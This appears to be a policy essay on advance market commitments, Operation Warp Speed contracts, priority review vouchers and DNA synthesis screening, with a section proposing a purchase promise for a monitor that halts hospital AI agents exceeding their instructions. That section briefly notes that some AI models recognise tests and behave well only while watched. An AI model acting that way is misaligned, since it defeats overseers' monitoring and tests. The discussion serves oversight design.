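GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Pfizer signed the first contracts in 2010, each promising 30 million doses a year. By the end of 2019, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccine, according to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report*. The share of eligible children who received the vaccine rose from zero in 2009 to 19 per cent in 2013 and 48 per cent in 2018. Manufacturers supplied 161 million doses in 2019.

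Poor countries also got the vaccine unusually soon. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), the first evaluation of the scheme's results, found that the new versions reached poor countries one year after rich ones, whereas the original pneumococcal vaccine took nine years. In six years, 53 countries introduced the vaccine, compared with only 19 for the vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, over the same length of time.

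Kremer and colleagues estimated the commitment's effect by comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi also paid for but without an advance commitment to its makers. Coverage in the poor countries that Gavi supports caught up with coverage worldwide almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. If it had spread at the rotavirus vaccine's slower rate, they calculate, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. At three doses per child and 0.063 years of healthy life saved per dose, that comes to more than 12 million healthy years.

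This is the best available estimate of additionality, but it depends heavily on a single comparison. The ratio can rise because Gavi countries are quick or because the rest of the world is slow, and by 2018 pneumococcal coverage was higher in Gavi countries than elsewhere. The vaccine also had other support. Boston Consulting Group mentions a WHO recommendation, earlier work to make governments aware of the disease, and more than $1.18 billion of Gavi's ordinary funds by March 2015, when the commitment itself had paid out $851 million. The Unjournal, which published outside reviews of the economists' paper, recommended further tests of how robust the estimates are.

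The number of lives saved is less certain than the coverage. Kremer and colleagues credit the vaccine with saving an estimated 700,000 lives by about 2020. Chen et al. (2024) later estimated that one of the two main versions could prevent 697,000 deaths in 112 countries between 2000 and 2030, with a plausible range of 359,000 to 1.04 million. The later estimate is nearly the same but covers a much longer period and more countries, which suggests that the earlier figure was too high. The donors originally hoped to prevent 7 million deaths by 2030.

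A lower death toll also weakens the claim that the vaccine was a bargain. Kremer and colleagues cite a 2011 estimate that it cost $83 to save a year of healthy life. Even at several times that cost, the vaccine would still count as highly cost-effective by WHO's standard at the time, which was anything below a country's average annual income per person. But as the economists point out, this does not prove that the commitment was cost-effective, because nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment.

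### Paying for vaccines that were nearly finished

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) argues in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that the scheme chose the wrong target if its purpose was to speed up research. MSF points out that poor countries lacked the vaccine because of its price, and that other manufacturers had already begun developing their own. Boston Consulting Group likewise reports that two suitable vaccines were in advanced development when the donors chose pneumococcus in 2006, and that both became available about when their makers had expected. A final evaluation for Gavi found no evidence that the commitment had accelerated research on new vaccines, although the commitment did encourage manufacturers to supply existing ones in multi-dose vials, which cut costs.

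Defenders reply that the money was mainly meant to get factories built. Kremer and colleagues argue that once a vaccine is nearly ready, the main problem is persuading companies to make enough of it for poor countries. Building a large factory before agreeing on a price weakens a company's bargaining position, so companies tend to build smaller ones. Boston Consulting Group confirmed that GSK and Pfizer each expanded production because of the commitment, although they had planned or begun some of the expansion before it. The scheme can therefore largely be defended as a way to increase manufacturing, but not as a way to encourage research.

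Even so, the companies did not build enough capacity. MSF reports shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. The shortages were partly due to how UNICEF bought the vaccines on Gavi's behalf. The first tender was for 60 million doses a year, well short of the 200 million target, and UNICEF repeatedly held back some of the later demand to leave room for a third manufacturer that would compete on price. GSK and Pfizer expanded less as a result, and the competitor took another decade to arrive.

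That competitor was the Serum Institute of India, the first manufacturer from a developing country to join (Gavi, 2020). In June 2020 it agreed to supply 10 million doses a year at $2 each. Because it joined late, Serum received 5 per cent of the fund, while GSK and Pfizer received 82 per cent. Serum had also received grants from the Gates Foundation, so the commitment was not the only reason it developed its vaccine. Kremer and colleagues think that holding money back may have encouraged Serum to enter, but it also left some children without a vaccine during the shortages.

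MSF also objects that $3.50 was too high. Manufacturers disclosed little about their costs, so the donors set the price without knowing how low they could go. Kremer and colleagues reply that setting the price too low is far worse than setting it too high. A slightly high price wastes some of the donors' money, but if the price is too low, companies may refuse to take part and children go without the vaccine.

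They put numbers on this by comparing $3.50 with $2. Let h be the amount of healthy life, in years, that a dollar would save if donors spent it on something else. The lower price is better only if the risk that companies refuse it is below

1.50h ÷ (0.063 − 3.55h)

The numerator is the benefit of spending the saved $1.50 elsewhere. The denominator is the benefit of a $2 dose minus the benefit of spending its full cost, including delivery and the subsidy, elsewhere. If saving a healthy year elsewhere costs $1,638, the average annual income per person in Gavi countries in 2009, the limit is 1.5 per cent. (The main text of their paper gives 4 per cent for what appears to be the same case.) Donors should then accept the higher price even if the risk of refusal is small. But if they could save a healthy year elsewhere for $150, the limit rises to about 25 per cent, and bargaining becomes much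 more attractive. The reply to MSF is therefore convincing only if donors had no very cheap alternatives. Kremer and colleagues also concede that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less.

The same reasoning applies to what the receiving countries pay. They contributed $0.20 a dose, and India, by far the most populous eligible country, did not begin using the vaccine until 2017, and then in only five states. The economists calculate that an increase of less than 5 per cent in the number of vaccinated children would have been enough to make a free vaccine worthwhile, even with the $150 alternative. Full Indian participation could have increased the number by about 53 per cent. Nobody knows whether the 20-cent charge delayed India, but a large subsidy for manufacturers does little where governments do not order the vaccine.

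### Operation Warp Speed's contracts

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to develop and supply vaccines against Covid. It signed advance purchase agreements while the vaccines were still in trials, and negotiated a separate price with each company. A ten-year offer would have been too slow in a pandemic. The government supported six main candidates, two from each of three types of vaccine technology.

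| Developer | Early federal commitment | Doses | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | $1.95 billion | 100 million | December 2020 |
| Moderna | Up to $2.48 billion | 100 million | December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | About $1.5 billion | 100 million | February 2021 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | 100 million | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | Up to $1.2 billion | 300 million | None |
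| Sanofi and GSK | Up to $2.1 billion | 100 million | None |

Backing several candidates reduced the risk of ending up with no vaccine. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, six candidates would give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. Their chances were not independent, however, because all six vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the same protein on the virus, and all might have failed if that protein had been a poor target. Using three technologies protected against other problems, like a whole type of vaccine proving unsafe or hard to manufacture.

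The commitments in the table total about $10.8 billion. Up to $4.9 billion of that was for the three candidates that the FDA authorised late or never. Nobody knew in the summer of 2020 which three they would be, so these commitments look wasteful only in hindsight.

The programme also had companies manufacture vaccines while the trials were still running. A company normally waits for good results before paying for large-scale production, since it would have to throw the doses away if the vaccine failed. Suppose the final trial takes five months and preparing a factory takes six. Doing one after the other takes 11 months, but doing both at once takes six. If early production costs $500 million and the vaccine has a 30 per cent chance of success, starting early would save five months if the vaccine worked, but there is a 70 per cent chance of losing most of the money. A company would rarely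 take this risk alone, because most of the benefit of an earlier vaccine goes to other people.

### Pfizer's order and Moderna's grant

Pfizer's contract, signed in July 2020, was close to pure pull funding. The government would pay $1.95 billion, or $19.50 a dose, after the FDA had authorised the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered the doses. Pfizer took no development money from the programme. In September, its chief executive, Albert Bourla, said the company was investing at least $1.5 billion and that losing the money if the vaccine failed would be painful but survivable.

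Moderna had never brought a product to market and could not take the same risk. BARDA agreed to pay it up to $955 million for development, including the large final trial. In August the government ordered 100 million doses for up to $1.525 billion, or $15.25 each. The total comes to almost $25 a dose when the development money is included, so Moderna's doses were cheaper than Pfizer's only if that money is left out.

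The two companies started their final trials on the same day in July and received authorisation a week apart in December. Earlier vaccines had usually taken many years to develop. The results suggest that a government can match its terms to the company, though they do not show that either push or pull was faster. A rich company could finance development itself once it had a large order, while a small one needed money before it had anything to sell.

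Pfizer is still an imperfect example of what a purchase order can do alone. Its German partner, BioNTech, which designed the vaccine, received up to €375 million from the German government. The two companies had also begun working together in March, four months before the US order. Demand for a Covid vaccine was already so high that Pfizer could expect to sell every dose it made. The order gave Pfizer more confidence to expand production and secured early doses for the United States. Moderna's grant probably added more, because the company would have found it harder to pay for a large trial and a manufacturing network at the same time.

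### What speed was worth, and what the state did itself

Saving even a little time could have repaid the cost. US economic output was about $1.75 trillion a month in 2020. If earlier vaccination raised output by 1 per cent for one month, the gain would be $17.5 billion, more than the six commitments in the table combined, before counting any lives saved.

*Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, published in *Science* in 2021 by a group of economists including Kremer and Snyder, made a more careful estimate for the whole world. It estimated that capacity to vaccinate another billion people a year would end the global vaccination campaign more than four months sooner. It valued the benefit at between $576 and $989 per course of vaccine, compared with $39 for two doses at Pfizer's US price. The estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly vaccination would restore normal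 life, but the benefit would exceed the price even if those assumptions made it ten times too high.

These figures measure the value of speed, but Operation Warp Speed was responsible for only part of that value. Decades of public research had already produced much of the technology, including the tiny fat particles that carry the active material of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines into cells. Later purchases cost far more than the first contracts, and federal orders for Covid vaccines eventually totaled at least $29.2 billion.

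The government did much of the work itself. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health helped design Moderna's vaccine and ran its first human trial, and the agency's clinical networks supported several later trials. Military staff handled contracts and logistics. The government also used emergency powers to give vaccine makers priority for scarce materials, and shipped kits of needles and syringes to match the doses. A purchase order could not have replaced this work, because no single vaccine maker controlled the supply of glass vials or the country's hospitals.

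Production was still slower than planned. The programme aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The first doses were available on time, but the Government Accountability Office found that Pfizer and Moderna had released only 63.7 million by the end of that month. Committing money in advance had shortened the wait considerably, but it could not prevent early problems with a new manufacturing process.

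### What a workable promise needs

A purchase promise needs a specification, so that developers know what to make. It also needs an independent judge to decide whether a product meets the specification, and a payer that developers trust to have the money years later.

The pneumococcal scheme was strong on all three. WHO wrote a "target product profile" that set minimum requirements, including which strains the vaccine had to cover. An independent committee decided whether each vaccine met it. Donors paid the World Bank, which held the money for Gavi on its own balance sheet, so a manufacturer did not have to rely on six separate donors each time it delivered. But the World Bank's money covered only the supplement. In 2019, $374 million of the $448 million Gavi spent on the vaccine and related costs came from its general funds, so manufacturers also relied on donors to keep financing Gavi.

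Operation Warp Speed had an equally clear judge in the FDA, and its contracts committed money Congress had already provided. Its specification could be looser than the pneumococcal commitment's because the government was choosing among known companies and could talk to them every week.

A specification is harder to write for a product that is further from completion. Kremer and colleagues suggest using the buyers' contribution as a market test. If a vaccine meets the technical requirements but no country will pay even a small part of its price, the donors owe nothing. This also protects donors if the need disappears. They give the example of a malaria vaccine that arrives after genetic modification has wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. The test matters less for nearly finished products because buyers can already see what they are getting. *Designing Advance Market Commitments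 for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) also finds, using a formal model, that the best design depends heavily on how far the product has progressed.

Politics tends to push governments towards products that are nearly ready. A company with a product in late trials has more reason to lobby than one with a promising idea, and it will want a specification that fits its product and excludes its rivals'. Politicians also get a visible success sooner by backing a product that is nearly ready. Kremer and colleagues suggest announcing several commitments together, some for distant goals and some for close ones. Officials would still have to resist spending most of the money on the close goals, where it is likely to speed up research least.

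### A purchase promise for a defensive AI tool

People have already proposed applying these methods to AI, though not always for defence. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye calls for a public programme with clear benchmarks to create an AI system that could do ten years of AI research in one year. AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to build such a system, and it would make AI more powerful without necessarily making anyone safer.

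*Assuring growth* (2024), from the British think tank Social Market Foundation, comes closer to paying for protection. It recommends spending £50 million on prizes and milestone payments for AI assurance technology, tools that check whether AI systems work safely and as intended. It also recommends £10 million in seed funding and free access to public computers, so the plan combines push and pull incentives. In the United States, the Institute for Progress wants a consortium of government and industry to build and deploy technology for verifying how others use AI. Neither proposal includes a promise to buy a finished product.

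If £50 million all went to one tool with a 20 per cent chance of success, it would justify spending up to £10 million on development. That may be enough for a small software company, but it would not persuade a large AI developer to change its plans. A purchase promise could be larger without costing more up front, because the government would pay only for a tool that worked and that somebody wanted.

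A government could promise to subsidise a monitor that watches AI agents in hospitals and stops them when they exceed their instructions. The specification could require it to catch 95 per cent of harmful actions in a set of hidden tests, wrongly stop no more than one in 10,000 harmless ones, and work with agents from at least three developers. The government could pay 80 per cent of a £100,000 licence for the first 500 hospitals that chose a qualifying monitor, at a total cost of at most £40 million. Hospitals would each pay the remaining £20,000, so few would buy a monitor that passed the tests but disrupted nurses' work.

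These numbers are invented, and the hidden tests would be much harder to design than a vaccine trial. Bengio and colleagues warn that some models can recognise when they are being tested. An agent that does so might behave well during the test, leaving the monitor nothing to catch. The judge would need to plant harmful actions in realistic hospital work and keep changing them. The judge would also need to be independent of the companies selling monitors, so the decision couldn't be left to a consortium in which they have a vote.

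A fixed specification would also become outdated quickly. The pneumococcal strains a vaccine must cover change over years, but a monitor built for this year's agents may miss the tricks that next year's agents use. A ten-year contract would therefore need regular retesting, with payment stopping if the monitor fell below the standard. That would make developers' revenue less certain, so the government would have to offer more to compensate them. Shorter contracts, perhaps of two or three years, would probably be a better compromise.

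The strongest argument for the pneumococcal commitment, that it paid for factories, hardly applies to software, because copying a finished monitor costs almost nothing. The bottleneck is the staff needed to install it, connect it to old hospital systems and keep it up to date. A government could therefore promise to pay only for monitors that are still running after a year. It could also copy the vaccine scheme's price ceiling by requiring the developer to charge later customers no more than, say, £20,000. This would stop the developer from using a publicly funded lead to charge smaller hospitals whatever it liked.

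The British and US governments could meet the third condition more easily, since £40 million is a small sum for either. They could put the money in a separate account when they announce the offer, so that a later budget cut could not cancel it. The specification would be harder to get right. If officials cannot yet describe a good monitor well enough to test one, they would do better to pay for a few trials first, or to sign a first-customer contract with a company and learn from using its product. A binding promise to buy becomes more useful once officials have learned from those trials what hospitals need and how to test a monitor reliably.

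## A tradable right to faster drug review: the priority review voucher

A priority review voucher rewards the developer of one drug with a tradable right to faster review of another. The government doesn't have to appropriate money for the reward, so the developer doesn't have to trust that the money will be there years later, as a company relying on a purchase promise does.

David Ridley, Henry Grabowski and Jeffrey Moe of Duke University proposed the voucher in 2006 to encourage treatments for diseases of poor countries, where patients cannot pay enough to cover a developer's costs. A company with a potential best-seller in rich countries would pay well to start selling it sooner, and that payment could reward the developer of a malaria drug, for example. Congress adopted the voucher for tropical diseases in 2007 and extended it to rare diseases of children in 2012. In December 2016 it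 added medical countermeasures, the kind of product Project BioShield buys.

### How a company earns and uses a voucher

The FDA aims to finish an ordinary review within ten months and a priority review within six. It normally gives priority review only to drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. A voucher lets its holder get priority review for a drug that would not otherwise qualify.

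To earn a countermeasure voucher, a company had to develop a drug or vaccine against an official material threat, the same requirement as for a BioShield purchase. FDA's *21st Century Cures Act*, the agency's guide to the 2016 law, says the product also had to qualify for priority review and contain an active ingredient new to the FDA. The company asked for the voucher when it applied for approval, and the FDA answered in the approval letter.

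The company can then use the voucher for one of its own drugs, against any disease, or sell it to another company, which can sell it again. Whoever uses it must give the FDA 90 days' notice and pay a fee on top of the usual application fee. This extra fee was about $2.5 million in the 2025 fiscal year. The voucher never expires. It changes only the speed of the review, so the FDA still requires the usual evidence and can reject the drug.

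By September 2019 the FDA had awarded 31 vouchers, 19 for children's diseases, ten for tropical diseases and two for countermeasures, according to GAO's *FDA's Priority Review Voucher Programs* (2020). Companies had sold at least 17 and redeemed 16. Buyers redeemed 12 of those 16, so most redeemed vouchers had worked as Ridley and his colleagues intended.

### What four months are worth

Suppose a new arthritis drug would have sales of $1.2 billion a year, and its maker keeps 60 per cent of that after production and marketing costs. Four extra months on the market would bring in $400 million in sales and $240 million in profit. If the FDA has an 85 per cent chance of approving the drug, the expected gain is $204 million. Subtracting the $2.5 million fee, the company should pay at most about $201 million for a voucher. For a drug with a quarter of those sales, the limit is less than $50 million.

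These invented figures don't account for the slow start of most new drugs, which rarely reach full sales in their first four months. But the patent expires on the same date either way, so launching early moves the whole rise in sales forward and adds about four months of sales at the later, higher rate before cheap copies arrive. The company has to wait years for much of that money, which makes the voucher worth less today.

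A voucher can be worth more to a company that faces a competitor. Three of the seven drug companies that GAO consulted said they might use one to reach the market first, because doctors who are used to one drug may not switch to a later one.

### Why the price falls as vouchers multiply

Suppose five companies value a voucher at $300 million, $200 million, $150 million, $100 million and $50 million. If only one voucher is for sale, bidding should push the price to at least $200 million. If three are for sale, the third has to go to the company that values it at $150 million, and because the vouchers are interchangeable, all three will sell for between $100 million and $150 million. Each seller gets less than it would have as the only seller, though its drug is just as useful.

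The buyers also keep part of the benefit. At $125 million each, the three sellers receive $375 million for rights worth $650 million to the buyers, so the other $275 million goes to companies that already have profitable drugs.

Actual prices have varied at least as much as in this example.

| Sale | Seller | Price |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | BioMarin | $67.5 million |
| May 2015 | Asklepion | $245 million |
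| August 2015 | United Therapeutics | $350 million |
| February 2017 | Sarepta | $125 million |
| 2025 | Zevra | $150 million |
| 2025, disclosed January 2026 | Jazz | $200 million |
| Early 2026 | Cyprium | $205 million |
| June 2026 | Denali | $195 million |
| Second half of 2026 | Ultragenyx | $210 million |
| Autumn 2026 | Egetis | $190 million |

GAO compiled voucher prices up to 2019 and found that vouchers sold for between $80 million and $130 million after the start of 2017. The FDA had awarded no vouchers from 2010 to 2012, but it awarded eight in the 2018 financial year. Several people told GAO that a larger supply could reduce the price, so each new voucher scheme can weaken the incentive that the older ones provide.

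The FDA wound down the paediatric scheme in December 2024, after Congress failed to renew it. BioSpace's *Jazz Sells Priority Review Voucher for $200M as Program’s Renewal Languishes* (2026) reports that vouchers sold for $158 million just before the lapse and $150 million in February 2025, and that Jazz sold one for $200 million later that year. Prices stayed high after Congress renewed the scheme in February 2026, as BioSpace's *Denali sells FDA voucher for $195M to support neurodegenerative pipeline* (2026) reported in June, so scarcity during the lapse may not fully explain them. Either buyers expect few new vouchers soon, or they have more valuable drugs to use them on. Ultragenyx sold two vouchers in 2018 for a combined $210.6 million and one in 2026 for almost the same amount, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ultragenyx Lands $210M Deal To Sell FDA Priority Review Voucher*.

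A company that sells a voucher may have to share the money. Jazz kept half of its net proceeds, and Egetis Therapeutics owes about half to the former owners of a business called RTTI. Asianet Newsable's *FBIO Shares Rally After Unit Sells Priority Review Voucher For $205 Million* reports that Cyprium owes 20 per cent to a US public research institute for child health.

### From a Covid vaccine to an RSV vaccine

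Moderna earned a countermeasure voucher on 31 January 2022, when the FDA approved its Covid vaccine, Spikevax. On 31 May 2024, the FDA approved Moderna's mRESVIA, a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common winter virus that can be dangerous for older people. FDA's *Notice of Approval of Product Under Priority Review Voucher* (2026) confirms that Moderna redeemed a countermeasure voucher for mRESVIA. This was presumably the voucher from Spikevax, though Moderna could have bought another.

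The timing mattered because GSK and Pfizer had launched RSV vaccines in 2023, and RSV usually starts spreading in autumn. Approval in May gave Moderna the summer to prepare. A decision four months later would have come at the end of September, after autumn vaccinations had begun. For a seasonal vaccine, a four-month gain can therefore save much of a year's sales.

The voucher probably did much less for defence against Covid. By the time Moderna received one for its vaccine, Spikevax, Operation Warp Speed had already funded the vaccine's development and ordered doses, and Americans had been receiving it for more than a year. Moderna got the voucher because Spikevax met the conditions in the law.

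The same doubt applies to other awards. Four of the nine countermeasure vouchers went to Covid products with large sales: Spikevax, the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine, Gilead's remdesivir and Pfizer's Paxlovid. Two more went to SIGA's smallpox antiviral and Bavarian Nordic's smallpox vaccine, which Project BioShield had agreed to buy years before the FDA approved them. The remaining three went to two Ebola treatments and a skin graft for burns.

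Companies have used other countermeasure vouchers on drugs for migraine, eye disease, a rare blood disorder and type 2 diabetes. The diabetes drug was Eli Lilly's Mounjaro, which has since become one of the world's best-selling medicines. Four months of sales of such a drug can total billions of dollars, far more than any recorded voucher price.

### Whether vouchers lead to new drugs

GAO searched research published between 2009 and May 2019 and found 77 relevant articles, only four of which analysed data on drug development. One, from 2016, concluded that it was too early to tell. The other three each covered one of the schemes.

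Jain, Hwang and colleagues counted the new drugs for tropical diseases that entered human trials before and after 2007. GAO reports that they found no increase, and that these drugs' share of all drugs in development fell slightly. The study did not test whether vouchers helped companies finish drugs already in trials, which is a serious gap because finishing those drugs can also save lives.

The paediatric study, *Impact Of The Priority Review Voucher Program On Drug Development* (Hwang, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), had a better comparison. It compared drugs for rare childhood diseases with drugs for rare adult diseases, which could not earn a voucher. Any general change in science or investment that encouraged work on rare diseases should have shown up in both groups. The voucher scheme was not associated with any change in the rate at which new paediatric drugs started or completed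 trials. After it began, however, paediatric drugs became more likely to move from Phase I, the first small safety trials, to Phase II, which looks for early signs that a drug works. *Rare Pediatric PRV Program Not Linked to Uptick in New Drugs* (Brennan, 2019) adds that this difference did not appear in later stages.

Vouchers start so few projects partly because delay and the risk of failure reduce their value to a company at the outset. Suppose a voucher will sell for $150 million. A company about to begin human trials might expect a 10 per cent chance of approval in eight years. If its investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, the voucher is worth about $7 million to it today, which is unlikely to decide whether it spends hundreds of millions on a drug. If the drug is two years from approval and has a 60 per cent chance, the voucher is worth about $74 million. That higher value doesn't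 explain why Hwang and colleagues saw no effect in later stages, but companies may already push ahead with almost any drug that gets that far.

The schemes also repeatedly came close to expiring. The drug industry puts the average development time at more than ten years, but the countermeasure voucher existed for less than seven, so a company that started from scratch in 2017 could not reasonably have counted on receiving one.

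GAO cites a 2018 study by Sinha, Jain and colleagues, which found that 25 of the 26 countermeasures in human trials had direct or indirect public support. This suggests that the government was already supporting most of the field by means other than the voucher. However, the study did not test the voucher, which was barely a year old, and a project with a federal grant might still need more money to finish.

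Companies are more positive. All seven that GAO consulted said vouchers had influenced their decisions. Six called them one factor among several, and one said its voucher had been pivotal. A small non-profit developer told GAO that it relied entirely on selling its voucher to get its drug to patients. GAO chose companies that had earned, bought or used vouchers, so all of them had reason to want the schemes to continue. The non-profit's account is still hard to dismiss, because a sum that makes little difference to a large drug maker may be most of a small organisation's budget.

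The National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD, 2024), a US patient group, counted 53 paediatric vouchers awarded for drugs against 39 diseases by April 2024, and credits the scheme with encouraging companies to develop them. The count doesn't show how many of those drugs companies would have developed anyway. RAPS's *Drugs in rare pediatric disease priority review voucher program have similar revenue* describes a study by Liu and colleagues which found that drugs in the scheme earned about as much as other branded drugs. If so, some of their makers had enough reason to develop them without a voucher.

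### Costs outside the budget

Companies disclosed spending $513 million on vouchers earned in 2024, according to BioSpace's *Rare Pediatric Disease Vouchers Reauthorized, PBM Reform Funded*. This spending does not appear in the federal budget. The buyers hope to earn it back from the extra months of sales, so much of the money comes from patients, insurers and public programmes such as Medicare, which pay a branded drug's price for four months longer. In return, patients get the drug sooner. That may be worthwhile for a drug like Mounjaro, but vouchers are designed for drugs whose review the FDA would not otherwise have sped up.

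The FDA also has to fit the same review into less time. It told GAO in 2016 that the paediatric scheme put a substantial strain on its staff. The agency cannot predict whether the next voucher will be used for a diabetes drug or an eye drug, and 90 days may be too short to find the right specialists. More than 11 of its offices work on the schemes, and they also have to answer investors' questions and decide which tropical diseases to add to the list. Reviewers who rush to finish a voucher drug may have less time for one that matters more to public health.

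This problem is small, however, because redemptions made up less than 1 per cent of the FDA's reviews in every year from 2011 to 2018. Companies also paid almost $44 million in voucher fees for the first 16 redemptions, about $2.75 million each. Nobody knows whether that covers the cost, because the FDA does not track what it spends on the schemes. The agency once opposed renewing the paediatric voucher, according to Pink Sheet's *Review Voucher Program For Rare Pediatric Diseases Should Not Be Reauthorized*, and suggested that a longer period without competition might be a better reward. By April 2019 it had told GAO that it had no position.

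Vouchers can also reward work that somebody has already done. A drug can earn a voucher if it is new to the FDA, even if doctors abroad have prescribed it for years. Chemo Research received one in 2017 for benznidazole, which Latin American doctors had used against Chagas disease for decades. Some researchers want to limit vouchers to drugs that are new worldwide. One drug company objected that developers would then seek US approval first, which would delay tropical medicines in the countries that need them most.

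A voucher also does not require its recipient to supply the drug at an affordable price. Some people GAO interviewed wanted applicants to submit a plan for getting the drug to patients, though others doubted that the FDA could enforce one. The lack of a supply requirement is a serious weakness for countermeasures. Unlike BioShield, which pays for stockpiled doses, a voucher rewards only approval, and an approved anthrax drug protects few people if nobody has manufactured it before an attack.

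### One scheme renewed, another lapsed

The tropical disease voucher scheme has no expiry date. The FDA lost its power to award countermeasure vouchers after 1 October 2023, but companies can still use the ones they already have.

Congress could have extended the countermeasure voucher when it tried to renew the wider preparedness law in 2023. Axios (2023) reported that Bill Cassidy, the senior Republican on the Senate health committee (HELP), wanted to include the extension, while the chairman, Bernie Sanders, opposed it. A HELP Committee draft contained both Cassidy's section on priority review and a rival one from Sanders that would have required reasonable prices for products developed with BARDA's support. Congress never passed the full renewal.

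The paediatric scheme had broader support but still took more than a year to revive. The House passed an extension by voice vote in September 2024, according to Axios (2024), but the Senate did not pass it. In December 2025 Sanders opposed a separate renewal bill because he wanted the voucher in a larger health package. A spending law that took effect on 3 February 2026 revived the scheme and lets the FDA award vouchers until 30 September 2029.

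That law also orders a new GAO study of whether the paediatric vouchers work. JD Supra's *Will Congress ‘Give Kids A Chance’ by Resurrecting FDA’s Rare Pediatric PRV* lists sale prices, FDA workload and unmet medical need among the topics the bill set for the study. But GAO has five years to report, so its findings will probably arrive after the scheme expires, as Mondaq's *Congress Rallies To Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* (2026) points out. Congress may have to decide on the next renewal without them.

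The FDA also created its own voucher, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which companies cannot sell. *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026) reports that the agency paused the program in November 2026 after experts repeatedly questioned how it awarded the vouchers. The vouchers Congress created are less open to this criticism because the rules for which products qualify are written into law.

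It is unclear whether any current bill would bring back the countermeasure voucher. The obvious candidate is the preparedness bill that Representatives Trahan and Dunn introduced in November 2026, but if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, it will die and the next Congress would have to start again. Gardner (2026), in *Biopharma likely to climb higher after ‘blue wave,’ analysts say*, reports that Democrats won control of the next Congress. Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, could then chair the health committee again, which would make a revival harder. Murphy (2026), in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, attributes the renewal's slow progress partly to the size of the bill, so its sponsors may not want to add a disputed measure.

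### Whether to bring back the countermeasure voucher

Supporters can argue that a voucher, once awarded, keeps its value regardless of the next year's stockpile budget. The government pays nothing if a product fails, and the voucher lets a small company raise money without giving investors a share of the business. One organisation told GAO that vouchers had been pivotal to the financial plans of small companies working on countermeasures.

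The arguments against these vouchers are that most of the companies already had public money, and that issuing more vouchers would lower the price developers of tropical and paediatric drugs get for theirs. The size of the reward also doesn't depend on how serious the threat is. A treatment for a rare chemical injury earns the same voucher as a vaccine that could stop a pandemic, and the voucher's price depends on how many drugs for diseases like arthritis or diabetes are nearing approval. With a purchase contract, officials can offer more for the products they need most.

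On the evidence so far, reviving the old scheme unchanged would mainly reward products the government already pays for. A narrower version would be easier to defend. Congress could exclude products with a large federal purchase contract, or follow a suggestion made to GAO and reserve vouchers for developers that could not finish a drug without one. Congress could also make the scheme permanent, so that a company starting today could expect it to still exist in ten years.

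Some developers lost little when the countermeasure voucher lapsed, because their diseases are also on the tropical disease list, which includes Ebola, dengue, Zika and chikungunya, but not anthrax, smallpox or nerve agents. A team from BARDA's antiviral competition that won approval for a dengue drug could still earn a voucher, worth about $200 million at 2026 prices. The money would come too late to pay for the human trials, but the prospect of it might help the team find investors to fund them.

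## Funding conditions and mandates: screening orders for synthetic DNA

Like the priority review voucher, a condition on research grants can promote a defence without new spending on rewards. Since 2024 the US government has used such a condition to encourage synthesis screening, the practice of checking synthetic DNA or RNA orders, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. Researchers who accept federal life-science funding must buy their DNA from suppliers that screen. Federal grants pay for a lot of DNA, so suppliers have a commercial reason to screen, and software developers have a reason to improve screening tools.

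Synthetic DNA became a security concern in 2002, when researchers used it to build poliovirus (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). The materials would now cost less than 1 per cent of what they did then, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). Its writers work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds some of the groups building screening tools, so they know the field well but are also advocates.

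### What suppliers check, and what it costs

When a customer orders a sequence, the supplier's software compares it with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order, for example by looking at publications, institutional affiliations and sanctions lists. If the software flags the order, a specialist investigates before the supplier decides whether to make the DNA. The supplier may also report the order to the authorities.

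Comparing sequences costs little because free software can do it. The larger expense is skilled labour, especially for checking customers. In a study that IFP cites, a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted process cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so checking a new customer would cost 7 to 20 per cent of the first order with a human reviewer and 0.6 to 1.7 per cent with the AI-assisted process.

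That study measured customer checks, not how many dangerous sequences suppliers catch. A 2025 test suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. IFP reports that experts argued about the test's methods, but that several unpublished studies supported its general finding. The researchers kept those studies private partly to avoid revealing specific vulnerabilities. Keeping them private is sensible, but outsiders then have difficulty comparing suppliers or telling whether they are improving.

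A supplier that screens orders when its rivals don't is paying for protection that mostly benefits other people. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* gives the view of an executive at a DNA supplier, for whom screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, while a rival that skips it may win the sale. IFP adds that misused DNA is difficult to trace to its manufacturer, so a careless supplier may never face any consequences. The risk is also easy to dismiss because nobody is known to have built a bioweapon from synthetic DNA.

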